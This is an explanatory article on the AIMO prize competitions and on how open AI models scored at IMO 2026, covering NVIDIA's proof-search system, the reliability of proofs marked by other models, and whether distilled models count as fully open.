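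Contestants had noticed the problem by AIMO 2. In Rute's thread, a user called RexWang reported that a notebook with a score of 10 could get 13 to 15 when resubmitted, and suggested averaging several runs. AIMO 3's organisers averaged two, which reduces the random variation by about 30% if the runs are independent. Rute had pointed out that entrants could defeat averaging by fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that every run gave the same answers. A seed that was lucky on the public problems would be no help on the private ones, but if enough teams entered, one would probably have a seed that was lucky on the private problems too.

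The same arithmetic favours the risky programs that Nakago describes. If 200 independent entries each have a 2% chance of reaching 45, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. Nakago compares them to entries in a Kaggle contest on forecasting college basketball, where winning entries usually include a deliberate bet on some team.

Nakago proposes two changes to the contest. The first is to give programs all the problems at the start, so that they could divide their time based on the whole set. This would remove much of the luck in managing time and make better use of the chips. The second is to let programs submit several answers, each with a level of confidence. A program would then get some credit for a right answer that came second in its vote, as o3-preview's did on three problems. But the scoring would be harder to understand, and teams might use the extra submissions to work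 out the hidden answers from their public scores. The first proposal seems easier to adopt because it leaves the scoring unchanged.

### Do right answers show sound reasoning?

Buzzard would give no marks for a bare answer to a proof question, but he wrote in Rute's thread that a right answer in AIMO is worth something, because the organisers choose problems on which even finding the answer is supposed to be hard. The range of possible answers is also so wide that a hundred blind guesses at an AIMO 3 problem would include the right one only about 0.1% of the time. Random guessing therefore cannot explain gpt-oss-120b's 49 out of 50.

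A model can reach a right answer by noticing a pattern or checking every case, without a proof that would satisfy an olympiad marker. RexWang gave the example of an OpenAI model that found the right answer to the first problem of IMO 2024 but skipped steps in the proof. In early 2025, *MathArena* found that the best models averaged over 85% on four contests that ask for final answers, yet none reached 25% on the proofs of that year's US olympiad. The olympiad problems were also harder, so the need for proofs does not explain the whole gap. Models have since become far better at writing proofs.

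Success at proofs does not guarantee a high AIMO score either. NVIDIA claims that its Nemotron-Cascade-2 model achieved gold-medal performance on the IMO 2025 problems. But according to the organisers' data, which Nitarach cites, it did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both AIMO 3 problem sets, whether it had one attempt or 100. Nitarach takes this to mean that ability on one benchmark does not carry over to another. However, Nemotron-Cascade-2 has about a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and the IMO claim and the AIMO test may have involved very different amounts of computing. The result is a good reason not to predict one score from the other, but it does not show that the IMO claim is false.

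In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, Štefánik and colleagues take a problem that a model has solved and alter it, for example by renaming variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typos. If the model fails on most of the altered versions, they label its original success as spurious. Contestants must predict the label, and may use the model's internal activity as well as its output.

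One problem asks for a length in a triangle with sides of 108, 126 and 39. The organisers have written its solution as a short program so that they can change the sides and calculate the new answer. In the original triangle, one angle is exactly twice another, which makes one side a tangent to a circle in the problem and allows a shorter solution. This solution is valid, but the same argument would fail for most other triangles. A solver that fails an altered problem may therefore have reasoned correctly about the original, using a method too narrow for the new version.

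The organisers' early examples include some large drops in accuracy. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on the triangle problem after the organisers reworded it. On other problems, gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 20% after an expert made changes that left the answer the same, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% after the organisers added typing errors. Qwen3.5, a model from Alibaba, fell from 100% to 10% when they altered a problem so that it had no solution. But the organisers chose these cases to show that their alterations can mislead models, and four of the nine concern the same model on the same problem, so the examples don't show how often a model that solves an AIMO problem would fail on an altered version.

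Predicting fragility from inside a model also looks difficult. In the organisers' own trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier based on the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One based on signs of the model's confidence reached 69%. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the first result is barely distinguishable from chance. The organisers' website lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The organisers had not published any results by early December.

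The challenge scores models on their final answers to the altered problems, so a model could pass every check with gaps in its proofs. Experts do read the proofs in the contest of six IMO-style problems that AIMO Prize (2026) announced for fully open models.

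## Have open models reached gold-medal standard?

Closed systems reached gold first. At IMO 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported. The IMO's committee marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's outside the contest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold At International Math Olympiad*. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks of 42 at IMO 2026, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Xiaohongshu submitted its proofs to the organisers for marking, but does not make clear who marked Huawei's. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored 42 in unofficial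 runs.

### NVIDIA's official gold

The best evidence that open models have reached gold-medal standard is NVIDIA's score of 30 points at IMO 2026, because the official graders awarded it. The system solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 completely, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6 raised its result from silver to gold.

NVIDIA built the system on its open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The system ran three versions of the model together: the original, one fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. To make the examples, the team had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, write and revise proofs for almost 16,000 hard problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums. More than half of the resulting 415,000 examples taught the model to check proofs. For reinforcement learning, the team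 kept 9,597 problems that the original model solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

The system worked only in ordinary mathematical language, without code, a proof checker or internet access. It handled each problem as follows:

1. Each of the three versions wrote 16 proofs for each of eight prompts, making 384 first attempts. The prompts suggested different strategies, such as breaking the problem into lemmas or looking for a counterexample.
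2. The two specially trained versions checked every proof eight times each. They gave it 1 if it was complete and correct, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had serious ones. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were 1.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the highest-scoring ones and sent each, with up to eight critiques, back to all three versions. Each version wrote four revisions, which gave up to 192 new proofs to check. The search could run for eight rounds in total.
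4. All three versions then marked up to three finalists on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. Each finalist received 48 marks, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

NVIDIA required unanimity because accepting a wrong proof does more harm than rejecting a right one. The system stops looking for a right proof once it accepts a wrong one, whereas a right proof that it rejects stays near the top of the list and can still be revised or submitted. In a test on 300 proofs from the team's practice problems, the panel accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Accepting proofs with 14 favourable judgements out of 16 would have let through 17% of the wrong ones. A jury of three closed models decided which proofs were right, so these figures leave out any mistake that the whole jury missed.

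Mixing models also helped more than running one of them for longer. On 30 practice problems, 128 attempts by the version trained with reinforcement learning produced accepted proofs for 13 problems. Doubling the attempts raised this to 14. Adding 64 attempts by the fine-tuned version instead, which took about as much compute, raised it to 15 and improved the best proofs for the other problems much more. Out of a possible 210 points for the 30 problems, the jury gave the mixture 159 and the doubled attempts 139.

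At the olympiad, the system finalised its four complete proofs within 76 minutes of the start of each session, and its submissions for Problems 3 and 6 within 100 minutes. It kept trying to improve those two until the four and a half hours were up, but found nothing better. The team then let it continue, and after nearly eight and a half hours it found a better proof for Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. It made no progress on Problem 3.

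The contest run took 4,800 hours of processor time, equivalent to more than 500 chips running throughout both sessions. Per problem, NVIDIA used about 8,000 times as much processor time as an AIMO 3 entry, on faster chips. Even the proof for Problem 1, which needed the least processor time, took 11.7 hours to find, more than twice what an AIMO 3 entry could use for the whole contest. The result shows that open models can reach gold with a large company's hardware, but it provides little evidence of what they can do within Kaggle's limits.

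NVIDIA released most of what another team would need to repeat the work:

- the two specially trained models, alongside the original;
- the fine-tuning examples and the problems for reinforcement learning;
- the code for searching and the recipe for reinforcement learning;
- the six submitted proofs;
- 200 new olympiad-level problems, written with the olympiad author Titu Andreescu, for testing other systems.

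### When a model marks the proofs

Near the end of the contest, NVIDIA's checkers put the system's score at about 32. The jury of closed models gave about the same total when it marked the proofs afterwards. The whole difference from the official score came from Problems 3 and 6. Even a two-point error out of 42 could turn a silver medal into a gold one, and many claims about open models at IMO 2026 rely on marks from other models.

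Grading errors are larger when the flaws are subtle. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad. Each mistake should lower the mark by a certain number of points. They then asked models to mark the 48 resulting solutions. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements most. Two human experts reached 0.76. When given a correct solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 under the usual methods. Without these aids, none scored above 0.53.

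Some models consistently graded too generously. By majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.4 points too many per solution, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave 2.2 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded proofs too low, while Google's Gemma-4-31B graded them too high. That study combined both with gpt-oss-120b in a panel of three so that their opposite biases might cancel in a vote. The biases may cancel, but a vote cannot correct an error that every model on the panel makes, such as the one that gave NVIDIA two extra points.

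Ospanov and colleagues had more success with a method in which a model writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The model then repeatedly judges which argument is fairest, with more checks for the promising marks. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a correct solution for comparison, so a system could not use it to check its own work during an olympiad.

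These solutions may be unusually hard to mark because people designed the mistakes to be easy to miss. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports close agreement between an automatic grader and human experts who marked without seeing its scores. The comparison covered one full run each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style proof problems. Marks given by models therefore seem good enough to compare systems whose scores are far apart, but not to decide whether a proof paper deserves 28 points or 30.

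### Unofficial scores for open-weight models

Cline's score of 30 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is one such case. Two models marked the proofs and a third resolved disagreements. Cline also ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, whereas an IMO contestant hands in one paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed only Problems 1, 4 and 5, for 21 points, and got the other nine from partial credit on the remaining three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro also reached 30 with three complete proofs and nine points of partial credit. Official graders gave NVIDIA only one point for each of its two incomplete proofs. If they had been as strict with the three models in Cline's test, none would have won gold.

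The case for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is stronger, although its scores varied between runs. Cline gave it 35 points. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported 42, as did *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026). In the latter, Kimi K3 worked inside a harness, a program that gives a model instructions and tools and controls its next step. This harness ran the model through repeated sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. The lowest score is six points above the gold boundary, so a generous grader is less likely to have changed the medal.

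*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) also shows how much the harness can matter. It compares models in their makers' own coding agents with the same models in AutoFyn, a harness that starts a fresh session for each round of work and passes on a summary of what the model learned in earlier rounds. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 20.7 points over three runs in Z.ai's agent, close to the 21 that Cline gave it. In AutoFyn it averaged 32.0, above the gold boundary. The marking was also stricter than Cline's: a proof got no points if any essential step was missing, a different model audited each run, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

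The study does not establish why AutoFyn did better, because the harnesses differed in how long they ran, which tools they offered and whether they could look things up. AutoFyn also did not enable GLM 5.2 or two weaker Anthropic models to solve Problem 3, which they failed in all 18 of their runs across the two kinds of harness.

NVIDIA claims a gold-level result for Nemotron-Cascade-2 on the previous year's problems. The model used 128 first attempts and 64 checks of each, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). An IMO gold medallist marked the proofs, but the paper acknowledges that he was one of its co-authors, so the marking was expert but not independent.

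### A proof contest for fully open models

None of these results meets the rule of AIMO's June 2026 proof contest, which allows only OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus as base models. While experts marked the proofs, AIMO Prize (2026) invited people to discuss them on Kaggle. Yi-Chia Chen's ProofPilot Prize appears to come from this contest. Neither AIMO's announcement nor NII's gives the prize money or the scores, so the contest does not yet show how close fully open models are to gold.

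A better indication comes from the Fields Model Initiative, a project closely tied to AIMO. It helps run the Interpretability Challenge and supports the development of open mathematical models. In July it held a joint event with NII, where AIMO's main organiser, Simon Frieder of the University of Oxford, was to speak alongside contestants. The initiative and NII's centre for language models also provided the resources for *FM-Pochi-32B*, a model for writing proofs. It starts from OLMo 3.1 32B Think, so it would meet the contest's rule on base models.

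FM-Pochi-32B was trained by distillation, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher. The smaller model learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which provide much more information than the finished text alone. Both models had to divide text into tokens the same way, so the developers first replaced OLMo's tokenizer with DeepSeek's. In the last stage, FM-Pochi-32B wrote its own solutions and learned from the teacher's probabilities for them.

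For IMO 2026, the developers used a loop much like NVIDIA's, with 64 proofs per round, 32 checks of each proof and up to eight rounds. Former IMO competitors marked the results without the official marking scheme and gave them 21 points. This is a bronze-level score, as the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists boundaries of 16 for bronze and 23 for silver.

| IMO 2026 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Marked by |
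|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 30 | Official graders |
| Kimi K3 (Cline) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | Models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Cline) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | Models |
| FM-Pochi-32B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | Former competitors |
| Median contestant (Cline) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 | Official graders |

FM-Pochi-32B completed the same three problems as its teacher did in Cline's test. The nine-point gap between them comes entirely from partial credit awarded by model graders, so the student may be closer to its teacher in ability than in total score. It is still far from gold-medal standard, and it solved the same three problems in a repeat run with more compute. Its developers warn that it is weak at hard combinatorics and geometry and can invent essential steps in a proof that reads well.

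On the IMO 2025 problems it scored 30 points, a silver-level result that year, but an OpenAI model marked its answers and the problems had been public for months. The 2026 score is more reliable because the developers had finished training every version before the contest began.

### Does a distilled model count as fully open?

FM-Pochi-32B's developers call it "fully open-source". Its starting model, OLMo, fits that description, but FM-Pochi-32B also learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose training data nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect. If that data included a test problem, FM-Pochi-32B could have learned the solution from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a search of OLMo's published data would not reveal it. The timing rules this out for IMO 2026 but not for older problems.

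On the other hand, a team can download DeepSeek-V4-Flash and repeat the distillation, which it could not do with a closed teacher model that its owner might change or withdraw. AIMO's announcement restricts only the base model, so the contest may well allow such a teacher. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since text written by other models is now common on the web and in training sets.

FM-Pochi-32B also falls short of OLMo's standard of openness for a simpler reason. Its model card links to the parameters, the code for running the model and the marked proofs, but not to the data or code for the distillation. Publishing those would make the model's own training fully open, although the teacher's would remain hidden. NVIDIA's system similarly depends on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but NVIDIA published the examples that model produced, so anyone can at least search them for a contest problem.

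### Has anyone won the grand prize?

As of early December 2026, neither AIMO nor XTX Markets is known to have announced a winner of the $5 million grand prize. NII's July notice about AIMO's winners did not mention the grand prize.

NVIDIA's official gold does not settle the matter, because only competitions that AIMO has approved count under the AIMO Prize conditions. There is no known statement on whether AIMO approved IMO 2026, and AIMO did not connect the June proof contest with the grand prize when announcing it. There is also no known announcement of a fourth progress prize.
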